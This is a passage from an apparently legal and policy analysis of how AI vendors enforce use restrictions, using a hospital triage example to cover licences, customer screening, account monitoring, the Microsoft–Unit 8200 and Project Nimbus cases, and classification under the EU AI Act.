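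When *Jacobsen* was decided, the Ninth Circuit presumed irreparable harm once a copyright owner had shown that it was likely to win, which made a copyright claim especially attractive to anyone seeking an injunction. The Ninth Circuit has since dropped that presumption. English courts are traditionally more willing to hold people to an express promise not to do something, so a vendor might find an injunction easier to get in England than in the Ninth Circuit.

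### Ending the service without suing

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that a vendor may not need a court to enforce its terms. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers can close the hospital's account, and they accept that this makes the terms more enforceable in practice. Blizzard blocked most of Glider's users in 2005, more than a year before its court case with MDY, but the block worked only until MDY changed Glider to avoid detection.

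The contract still matters when a vendor relies on its own power to end the service. If the vendor cut off a paying hospital without a contractual right to do so, the hospital could sue for the disruption. A clear ban on triage gives the vendor a defence, so the restriction can be valuable even if the vendor would never win damages for a breach.

An injunction would add little if the hospital had no other way to reach the model, but it would be more useful if the hospital kept opening new accounts through resellers. Someone who gets past a login can also face claims that don't depend on the use restriction. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI service and produce harmful images. The lawsuit was based largely on computer-crime and similar laws, and a court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Those laws would be little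 use against a hospital with a valid account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't commit the federal offence of exceeding their authorised access to a computer merely by misusing information they are entitled to reach.

Terms can also influence customers without a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley note that companies may obey a term of doubtful enforceability to avoid an expensive lawsuit that they would probably win, and they cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. A hospital's lawyers would probably advise against breaking an express ban, even if they doubted that a court would enforce it.

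But careful customers are the most likely to be put off. Henderson and Lemley warn that terms may discourage honest researchers while doing little to stop people who mean harm. Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, for example, forbade users to bypass its safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) considers voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones.

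AI developers have their own reasons not to sue. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce online terms strictly, other companies could cite the decision against it. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law would apply even to people who never accepted a vendor's terms, and enforcing it wouldn't depend on whether the vendor wanted to sue.

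California's AI Transparency Act combines the two approaches. Certain developers must require licensees, by contract, to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone could enforce the contract term. However, the Act itself requires the licensee to stop using the system once the developer revokes the licence, so that duty doesn't depend on the contract alone.

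### Open-weight models

Closing an account doesn't stop someone who has downloaded a model from using it, so the developer has to rely on the licence. Henderson and Lemley think licences are weakest in this situation.

The idea of using licences to control what people do with AI dates from 2018. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor et al., 2020) argues that developers should be able to set legally enforceable limits based on their own view of how others should use their systems. Contractor and colleagues expected these licences to complement legislation and help establish norms among developers. The licences are called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. One widely used version forbids using the model to provide medical advice or interpret medical results.

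Licences with behavioural use clauses spread quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted them by the end of 2023. Stable Diffusion and the language models BLOOM and Llama 2 were among the best known. McDuff and colleagues worried that too many versions would confuse users, and recommended standard clauses that could be adjusted for fields such as medicine. Their count does not measure how many users obeyed the licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that adoption was still growing and argued that developers need better ways to track compliance.

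RAIL licences require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to impose the same use restrictions on the people who receive it. Suppose a university group downloads a model under such a licence, trains it further on medical notes, and posts the result online without the restrictions. A hospital then downloads that version and uses it for triage. The university has broken its agreement with the developer, but the hospital has not, because it never agreed to the restrictions.

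If the developer owns a copyright in the weights, it can still sue the hospital. The university had no right to distribute the model without the restrictions, so the hospital may be using an unlicensed copy. Without a copyright, the developer has only a contract claim against the university, which may have little money and whose breach probably cost the developer nothing. American courts have sometimes let restrictions bind later holders of a particular object or piece of software, but Henderson and Lemley think they would be reluctant to do so for something the developer doesn't own.

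Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly repost models with the licence changed or missing. When copies of Meta's first Llama model appeared on unofficial sites in 2023, Meta sent copyright notices demanding their removal. It gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients began to contest the notices.

Meta could do little when researchers later adapted Llama for military use, which its policy forbade. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also played down the importance of a single outdated model, given how much China was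 already investing in AI.

Meta would have struggled to do more. It had no account to close, and the researchers may have obtained a copy without accepting Meta's terms. Even if an American court had ruled for Meta, the company would have needed Chinese authorities to enforce the judgment against part of their own military. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use, allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

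Several leading developers have stopped relying on such restrictions. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no use restrictions. Alibaba chose the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence for its Qwen3 models that April, as did OpenAI for its gpt-oss models in August and Mistral for Mistral Large 3 in December. OpenAI also added a short usage policy asking people to obey the law. Other developers kept restrictions that year. Google attached a list of prohibited uses to Gemma 3 in March, and Meta kept an acceptable use policy for Llama 4 in April.

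## How vendors screen customers and detect forbidden uses

A vendor can cut off a customer that breaks its terms only if it finds out what the customer is doing. It can ask the customer about its plans before granting access and monitor use afterwards, but both methods may reveal little about what happens at a triage desk.

### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected developers online access to its language model GPT-3. Developers had to pass a review before launching a product built on it. That September, OpenAI explained that its reviewers asked whether the company supported the use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the users would be. OpenAI worried most about products that let people generate large amounts of text from any request. It considered products safer if they kept to one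 topic, limited the length of answers, or had a person check the answers.

OpenAI asked developers to submit a review form with a short description of the product and a video of it running. The video could last up to two minutes per feature and had to show at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. Developers also stated the maximum length of inputs and outputs, described their customers and listed their safeguards. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

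OpenAI's guidelines graded uses by risk. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a programming guide, describes an application that answered questions only from a file its developer had written. Under the guidelines this was "almost-always approvable", although OpenAI still decided each case individually. An answer on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Is it allowed if I use the API*, ruled out open-ended chatbots because users might become attached to them or misuse them, or because the conversation might turn to medical or legal advice.

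The triage screen would probably have failed. *Doctor GPT-3*, by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, quotes OpenAI's guidelines, which classed healthcare as high-stakes and medical diagnosis as an unsupported use. The team, from the health technology company Nabla, tested GPT-3 on medical tasks anyway. In one test it missed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and in another it produced a reply endorsing suicide. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, had warned of a wrong answer to someone who asks whether they are having a medical emergency.

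The reviews could also end a product that people were already using. Jason Rohrer, a game designer, had built Project December, a GPT-3 service that let users create their own chatbots. One man made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. In 2021 OpenAI told Rohrer that to continue he had to stop users from building custom chatbots, filter sensitive topics and monitor users automatically, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI can revive the dead*. He refused to add the monitoring tool and lost access to the model, NDTV reported. Another developer complained in the forum thread that OpenAI had changed its rules halfway through the development of a product and no longer allowed it.

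By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reviewers could examine each application but couldn't read all that text. In November, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for access, crediting better safeguards, but still reviewed applications before launch. Developers had to wait for approval until October 2022.

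OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company ended the waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. By then it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be common. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation but also found spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output to make long disinformation articles harder to write, but a pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules.

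These findings support monitoring what customers do rather than trying to predict it, at least for deliberate misuse. The case for monitoring is weaker when a customer makes an honest mistake. A hospital that planned to use GPT-3 for triage would have told the reviewers so, and they could have refused before any patient was at risk. But they had no good basis for approving such a tool either, because a two-minute video can't show how often a model misses an emergency. OpenAI now leaves that judgement to developers. Its *Safety best practices* tells them to consider whether the model is fit for their purpose and to test it on a wide range of inputs.

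### Microsoft's Limited Access and Sensitive Uses

Microsoft still screens customers for some of its AI services. In June 2022 it began requiring customers to get approval to use its facial recognition, and it gave existing customers a year to do so, according to *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. The programme, called Limited Access, also covers synthetic voices and software that recognises people by their speech.

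Only companies that work directly with a Microsoft account team are eligible, which excludes many small firms. Applicants choose a use from a list and may use the service only for that purpose. Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal email addresses and may ask customers to verify their information again later. It says a decision usually takes five to ten business days. For facial recognition, Microsoft reserves complete discretion over which customers it accepts, and it prohibits use by or for American police departments. Customers do not need to register to use software that only detects a face in a picture.

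Microsoft's checks on synthetic voices go further. A customer who wants to copy an actor's voice must have the actor's written permission and upload a recording in which the actor acknowledges the plan. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Limited Access*, the company may compare that recording with the audio used to train the voice, to confirm that both come from the same person. The recording doesn't show what the customer will later make the voice say, so Microsoft also restricts each voice to the uses it has approved and requires customers to disclose that the voice is synthetic.

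Limited Access focuses on the customer and the purpose. A hospital might register to verify staff identities with facial recognition, but its name and stated purpose would not show how often the system would lock a nurse out of the medicine store. To find out, someone would have to test the cameras in the corridor where the hospital installed them.

Microsoft's internal review of its own higher-risk projects, called Sensitive Uses, also comes closer to a suitability assessment. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company says it has declined to build and deploy certain applications. Microsoft supported more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Teams building custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of them. A hospital that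 commissioned a triage system from Microsoft might get such a review, but one that bought ordinary access to a model and built the system itself would have no Microsoft project team to submit it for review.

The review of Copilot Health, Microsoft's consumer tool for health questions, shows what the process can cover. Reviewers worried that users would leave out important details. For example, someone with a sore calf might not mention a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The team designed the tool to ask follow-up questions, had members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluate it, and released it first to selected American adults in May 2026. Microsoft could do this because it was designing the whole product and knew who would use it.

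### Vetted access to models with advanced hacking skills

In 2026, AI companies also began restricting access to models that are especially good at finding flaws in software. In February OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals who verified their identity use its models for defensive security work with fewer refusals. Companies could apply on behalf of their teams. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected technology companies, including Microsoft, and organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

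These programmes mainly check who the customer is and why it wants the model. This makes sense for hacking, because the same request can help a bank repair its website or a thief break into it, and the main difference is who sent it. The checks are less useful for triage, because a reputable hospital would pass them and could still have an exhausted nurse use the model.

OpenAI has a broader procedure for exceptions to its usage policy, in which it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Reviewing safeguards brings OpenAI closer to assessing the setting where a system will be used, though OpenAI doesn't say that it tests systems there. A hospital whose nurses review every recommendation already complies with the general rule on medical decisions, so it would have no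 reason to apply for an exception.

### Finding forbidden uses after access

Once customers have access, vendors usually rely first on classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of forbidden content. OpenAI built early ones to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. A vendor can block a single answer when the score is high, or look for accounts that are flagged repeatedly. Staff may then review the account and warn the customer, limit the number of requests, or suspend or close the account. OpenAI lets customers appeal.

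Classifiers are poorly suited to detecting medical triage, because a message about a 68-year-old with chest tightness could come from a triage nurse, a student preparing for an exam or a worried daughter. The vendor would have a better chance if it looked at the whole account, where two hundred similar cases a day, arriving at all hours under the same instructions, would suggest an emergency department.

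Even then, the vendor would know only that the hospital was using the model for triage, which Anthropic allows with human review. If the nurse clicks "accept" without reading, nothing sent to the model shows this.

Vendors therefore also depend on reports from outsiders, who may know things that no conversation reveals. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it was first told of the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the court kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs. In a hospital, a similar report might come from a nurse who knows that nobody is checking the rankings.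 Patients are less likely to report anything, since they may not know which company made the model.

### What the enforcement figures leave out

Companies publish some figures on enforcement, but they are hard to compare:

| Company and period | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | About 1.45 million | Accounts banned |
| OpenAI, January to June 2025 | 75,027 | Reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material |
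| OpenAI, February 2024 to October 2025 | More than 40 | Networks of accounts disrupted and publicly reported |
| Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | Sensitive Uses reviews, whatever their outcome |

None of these figures shows how many businesses broke a rule on high-risk uses such as triage. Anthropic's total doesn't separate a hospital that ignored the rule on human review from a spammer who opened 1,000 accounts. The figures also exclude violations the companies missed. OpenAI's reports to the clearinghouse rose steeply from 947 in the first half of 2024, but the rise could reflect more users, new features or better detection as well as more abuse.

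Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3% of those appealed. The low rate is only weak evidence that few bans were mistaken, because Anthropic judged the appeals itself and most banned users never appealed. Some of those users were presumably spammers with no grounds for appeal, and others may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

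Earlier disclosures gave less detail. Klyman cites a 2024 comparison in which 10 of 14 developers gave at least some general details about enforcement, 8 said whether users could appeal and 7 said whether they explained their decisions to users. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. An outsider can't tell from this whether Google's customers had followed the policy or Google hadn't checked. Partnership on AI's guidance recommends regular reports with aggregate data on violations. To be useful to the hospital, these reports would need to break violations down by type of use and type of customer.

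Each company also sees only its own part of what an offender does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that people who abuse the company's models seldom use only one platform, and may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. The number of closed accounts therefore doesn't show how many operations ended, because some may have continued elsewhere.

### Why a vendor may see nothing

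What a provider can see depends largely on how the hospital obtains the model:

| How the hospital runs the model | What the provider can examine |
|---|---|
| On the provider's service, under standard terms | Requests and answers, for as long as the provider keeps them |
| On the provider's service, with a no-retention agreement | Each request as it passes through, but little or nothing afterwards |
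| Through a reseller | Whatever the reseller's contract and systems allow |
| On the hospital's own machines | Nothing, unless the hospital shares its records |

Hospitals have good reason to want a no-retention agreement, because their requests contain patients' symptoms and histories. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but the vendor's staff can't go back through a month of conversations and notice that they all came from a triage desk. Microsoft treats reduced monitoring of OpenAI's models on its cloud as a Limited Access feature, so customers have to pass a review to get it. This is sensible if the review is careful, since Microsoft will see little of how the customer uses the model afterward.

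A reseller may pass enforcement on to the customer. Databricks' *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* lists chat, access by outsiders, code and images as high-risk uses, and makes customers who use OpenAI's models on its data platform responsible for the safeguards. Chat applications must keep to a topic, people outside the customer's organisation must log in securely or leave a record of their identity or internet address, and a person must review any code before it is used. A hospital's triage tool that only nurses could open and that discussed only symptoms would meet the chat requirement even if no one had checked how many emergencies it missed. OpenAI's own usage policy would still require human review, but the hospital would have to know to look for it.

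Closed models, like open-weight ones, can run where the vendor can't monitor them, because some companies install them on a customer's premises. The vendor then has to rely on the customer's word, a contractual right to inspect records, or legal remedies for breach of contract.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a large vendor enforcing a use restriction against a government customer began with a news report. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. According to the report, intelligence officers had used the recordings to help choose targets for air strikes in Gaza.

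Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products. In May it said it had found no evidence to date that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, and cautioned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, it announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to oversee it.

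On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit within the ministry, along with their cloud storage and AI services. Smith cited the company's standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry's other contracts continued, including those for cybersecurity.

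Smith also said that Microsoft's investigators had not opened the customer's content. They had worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy promises to customers. Microsoft could see how much storage the ministry was buying, and where, but needed outsiders to tell it what the storage was for.

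The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, before Microsoft acted, and that intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could withdraw its own services from the surveillance, but a customer with that much money and technical skill could take its data elsewhere. A hospital would find it harder to move because it would have to test a new model from the beginning, though a hospital that had never tested its first model might switch in a week.

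### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon may have less freedom than Microsoft, which could rely on its standard terms. Both companies are bound by Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the same three news organisations reported that the contract barred them from suspending Israel's access or restricting how it used their products, even if the use broke their terms of service. A company that violated this ban would face financial penalties and a lawsuit. Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection because they feared that employees, shareholders or activists might press the companies to cut off the service.

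Google rejected the report's suggestion that it had agreed to anything improper and said its terms of service and acceptable use policy governed the contract. It has long maintained that Nimbus isn't aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. Amazon said it respected its customers' privacy, didn't discuss them without their consent and couldn't see what they ran on its systems.

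Google's reply and the report could both be true. Google's policy could apply to the Israeli government even if the contract prevented Google from imposing the usual penalty for breaking that policy. Google could then object to a forbidden use but not cut it off. The full contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether this is the case. Amazon's reply raises a more basic problem, because a company that can't see what a customer is doing may never learn of a forbidden use. In 2026 the Pentagon sought similar freedom from an AI company's restrictions, and the dispute became public.

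### The costs of strict enforcement

A vendor could catch more forbidden uses by keeping conversations longer and reading more of them, but this would expose the patients and employees whose details appear in them. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its staff review conversations when a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else, and that they may refer imminent threats to the police. Techdirt's *OpenAI's Answer to ChatGPT-Related Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) called this surveillance and doubted that reviewers could recognise a suicidal user who wanted to provoke the police into shooting. OpenAI said it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, but a reviewer who sees only a few messages could still confuse self-harm with a threat to others.

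Stricter enforcement would also punish more honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, 1,000 of which use its model for triage without human review, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 offenders and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. The provider could have staff check each flagged account before acting. At half an hour per account, this would take about 5,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. A large company could afford that, but reading an account's conversations for half an hour may not be enough to learn whether a nurse reviewed the answers.

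A mistaken ban could endanger patients. If the provider suspended the hospital's account at three in the morning, nurses who had come to rely on the screen would have to triage a full waiting room without it. For a use like this, a warning and a deadline would usually be safer than an immediate suspension, unless the model was making dangerous mistakes.

Researchers can also lose their accounts for useful work, because testing a model's safeguards often requires asking for things its terms forbid. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against research. OpenAI's policy of November 2026 forbids "unsolicited safety testing", though it allows research and model evaluation that follow its other rules. A hospital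 that tested its own triage screen would probably comply, but an academic who tried to provoke dangerous medical advice from the same model without asking OpenAI first might not.

Strict enforcement shuts out some people who have good reasons for a forbidden request. Klyman cites charities that help drug users avoid overdoses, whose work can look like a breach of a ban on content about illegal drugs. He also warns that people with little influence are less able to persuade a company that it has made a mistake. A two-person charity may have only an appeal form, while a large hospital can call its account manager to have a suspended service restored.

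## How regulators treat a provider's exclusion of high-risk uses

A provider's ban on triage can change the legal obligations of both the provider and a hospital using its system, even if the provider never finds out that the hospital has ignored the ban. Under the EU's AI Act, whether a product is high-risk depends partly on how its provider describes it, and providers of high-risk systems have to do far more testing and documentation than others. A provider therefore has a reason to exclude triage in writing even if it has no idea how well its model would perform at triage.

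### Intended purpose

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, which became law in 2024, a system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must check that product. A system is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Triage software, which ranks patients by urgency, may well be a medical device too, so it could be high-risk on both grounds.

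Both grounds depend on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, quotes Article 3(12), which defines this as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence is what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents, so a regulator can classify a system without observing its use.

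Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system must include such misuse in its risk assessment. For example, a firm that sells a triage tool for adults only must consider that a hurried nurse will sometimes use it on a child. A company that sells a writing assistant for discharge letters has no such duty because the assistant isn't high-risk, even if some nurse will predictably ask it which patient to see first.

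In medical device law, European courts had already given great weight to the manufacturer's stated purpose. In 2012 the EU's highest court ruled on a dispute over ActiveTwo, BioSemi's system for recording human brain activity. Brain Products, a competitor, wanted sales stopped because BioSemi had not certified the system as a medical device. BioSemi replied that it didn't intend the system for medical use. The court held that a manufacturer could not be required to certify a product it had not conceived for medical purposes.

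High-risk status brings duties that resemble a suitability assessment. The provider of a triage system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the data used to develop it, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate enough for its purpose. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the final conformity assessment itself. For medical devices above the lowest risk class, an outside body generally has to be involved.

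The hospital must also make its own assessment. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Hospitals will have to send the results to the authority that supervises AI products. The Act thus divides assessment between the provider and the deployer, much as in the third position on who should assess.

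Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only improves the result of something a person has already done. The exemption probably would not cover the design in which the model can only suggest a higher priority, even though the nurse ranks each patient first. It never applies to a system that profiles people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's health. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasoning before it sells the system, and has to register it.

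### The exclusion the Council proposed in 2022

The Commission's 2021 proposal was poorly suited to products without one fixed purpose. The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws, adopted a text that responded to this problem on 6 December 2022. Article 4b of that text would have applied the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to a high-risk use. The Commission would have adapted the requirements to such systems later.

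Article 4c would have exempted a provider from all these obligations if the provider explicitly excluded every high-risk use in its instructions or in the information that came with the system. The exclusion would have had to be in good faith, and it would not have counted if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that customers might misuse the system. A provider that detected or heard about misuse would have had to take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent further misuse.

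How many developers could have used this exemption depends on how strictly "sufficient reasons" is read. The developer of a popular chat model can be almost certain that someone will use it to rank job applicants or patients, whatever its terms say. A strict reading would therefore have exempted almost no such developers, while a lenient one would have required only a paragraph in the instructions. Critics feared the lenient reading. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued with more than 50 co-signatories that developers should not be able to avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

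The European Parliament preferred to put duties on developers of large models regardless of which uses they allowed, and the final Act does this for models. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation on what the models can and can't do. Some open-source models are exempt, but a developer can't avoid the duty by excluding high-risk uses. For complete systems, such as a chat assistant with its own interface, the Act kept the intended-purpose test and dropped Article 4c.

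Article 4c of the Council's text included a duty that has no close equivalent in the final Act. A developer that had excluded triage and then learned that a hospital was using its assistant for triage would have had to act. The final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale, but a developer whose exclusion keeps its assistant out of that category doesn't have that duty. It can still close the hospital's account, but Article 25, which now governs such cases, doesn't require it to.

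### What Article 25 does with an exclusion

*Article 25*, in the European Commission's online copy of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), lists three ways a distributor, deployer or anyone else can take over the duties of a high-risk system's provider. They can put their own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital would do the last of these if it made a general writing assistant the triage tool in its emergency department.

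Once that happens, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and "failure modes", and access for testing and validation. This is most of what the hospital would need from a developer for a good assessment. The regulation also made breaches of this duty subject to the Act's general fines, which go up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

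However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 version released such a provider from handing over documentation, and the 2026 version also releases it from cooperating. The amendment made the duty to help more demanding, but it also let providers avoid more of that duty by excluding high-risk uses.

The hospital becomes responsible for documenting a model it didn't build, including how the developer trained and tested it. The hospital doesn't know this, and the developer, the only company that could explain the model, may refuse to. In practice, the hospital probably couldn't lawfully use the model for triage at all. That may be a sensible outcome when the developer has said not to use the model that way. But the developer might know exactly which emergencies its model misses and still have no duty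 under Article 25(2) to tell a hospital that uses it for triage anyway.

Article 25(4) makes this less clear. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, with no exception for suppliers that have excluded high-risk uses. A developer could argue that it never agreed to supply its model for triage, but the text doesn't settle whether that would exempt it. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools and components doesn't cover open general-purpose models, and it is hard to see how the developer of such a model could sign an agreement with every hospital that downloads it.

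Article 25 of the AI Act also gives an exclusion some legal force. A vendor that sued the hospital for breaking its terms would probably recover almost nothing, but a regulator doesn't need to show that the vendor lost money. If the hospital has become the provider of a high-risk system without meeting a provider's duties, it has broken the Act. Member states can decide how far the fines apply to public bodies, so a public hospital's exposure will vary from country to country.

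### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Act required the European Commission to explain Article 6 by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports, and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act with final authority. Still, Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* calls following the draft "the only sensible approach for most businesses".

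Under paragraph 11, providers should describe what their systems do and what they are for, "leaving no ambiguity". A provider that intends its system for several settings should describe each of them, so that it is possible to tell whether any is high-risk.

Paragraph 12 applies this to general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk, especially when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Commission would look at the instructions, marketing and technical documents, and also at contracts, terms of service and usage policies, though Article 3(12) doesn't name these last three.

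Under the same paragraph, a statement in the terms that the provider excludes high-risk uses is not enough if its examples or product positioning promote them. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent "across all materials". The old disclaimers about nuclear plants and life support were seldom this thorough, and a vendor could add one to its licence without changing its marketing.

Paragraph 13 makes the provider responsible for deciding whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office generally supervises companies that develop both the model and the assistant built on it, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. National authorities would supervise the hospital.

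Paragraph 14 points out that distributors and deployers can become providers under Article 25. If the developer excludes triage everywhere but the reseller in the hospital's supply chain advertises the same assistant to emergency departments, the reseller may have changed the intended purpose itself.

Paragraph 12 could still change. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by late November. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November doesn't list one among the latest official developments. The Commission is also writing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described them in June as still in development, and they don't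 seem to have come out since.

### Triage under three presentations

Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant directly to hospitals across the EU, and one of them uses it to triage emergency patients. Everything happens after the high-risk rules take effect, and the final guidelines keep the draft's approach. Who the provider of the high-risk system is depends on what the developer has published:

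| How the developer presents the assistant | Is the assistant high-risk when sold? | Provider of the high-risk system | The hospital's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a help with any task, with no exclusion | Yes | The developer | Deployer |
| The terms exclude triage, but advertisements show nurses using it to rank patients | Yes | The developer | Deployer, possibly in breach of contract |
| The terms, manual, advertisements and sales staff all exclude triage and other high-risk uses | No | The hospital | Provider and deployer |

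Without an exclusion, triage is already part of the assistant's intended purpose under the draft, so the hospital hasn't changed that purpose by using the assistant for triage. Before selling the assistant, the developer should have assessed it for triage, recruitment, credit scoring and every other Annex III use it left open.

In the second case the advertisements defeat the exclusion, though this depends on what they show. An advertisement in which a doctor uses the assistant to shorten a discharge letter promotes a hospital use that isn't high-risk, and would be consistent with a ban on triage. A customer story about shorter waits in an emergency department would be harder to defend, even if it never used the word "triage". The hospital may still have broken its contract, because the AI Act doesn't cancel the vendor's terms.

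In the third case, the exclusion works. The hospital becomes the provider if using the assistant for triage amounts to modifying its purpose. That seems likely if managers have written instructions for the assistant and told every nurse to use it. It's much less clear if one nurse uses the assistant on her own phone. The hospital didn't decide on that use and may not know about it, so it would be odd to treat the hospital as the maker of a medical triage system. The guidelines on Article 25 would be the natural place to clarify which uses make the hospital the provider.

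The original example also includes a software firm that builds the nurse's screen on top of the developer's model. The firm sells a triage system under its own name, so it is the provider of that system in all three cases, and the hospital is its deployer. What the developer published mainly affects how much help it owes the firm. If the developer supplies only the model, without an interface, it has probably not supplied an "AI system" in the Act's sense, and the duties for models apply to it instead.

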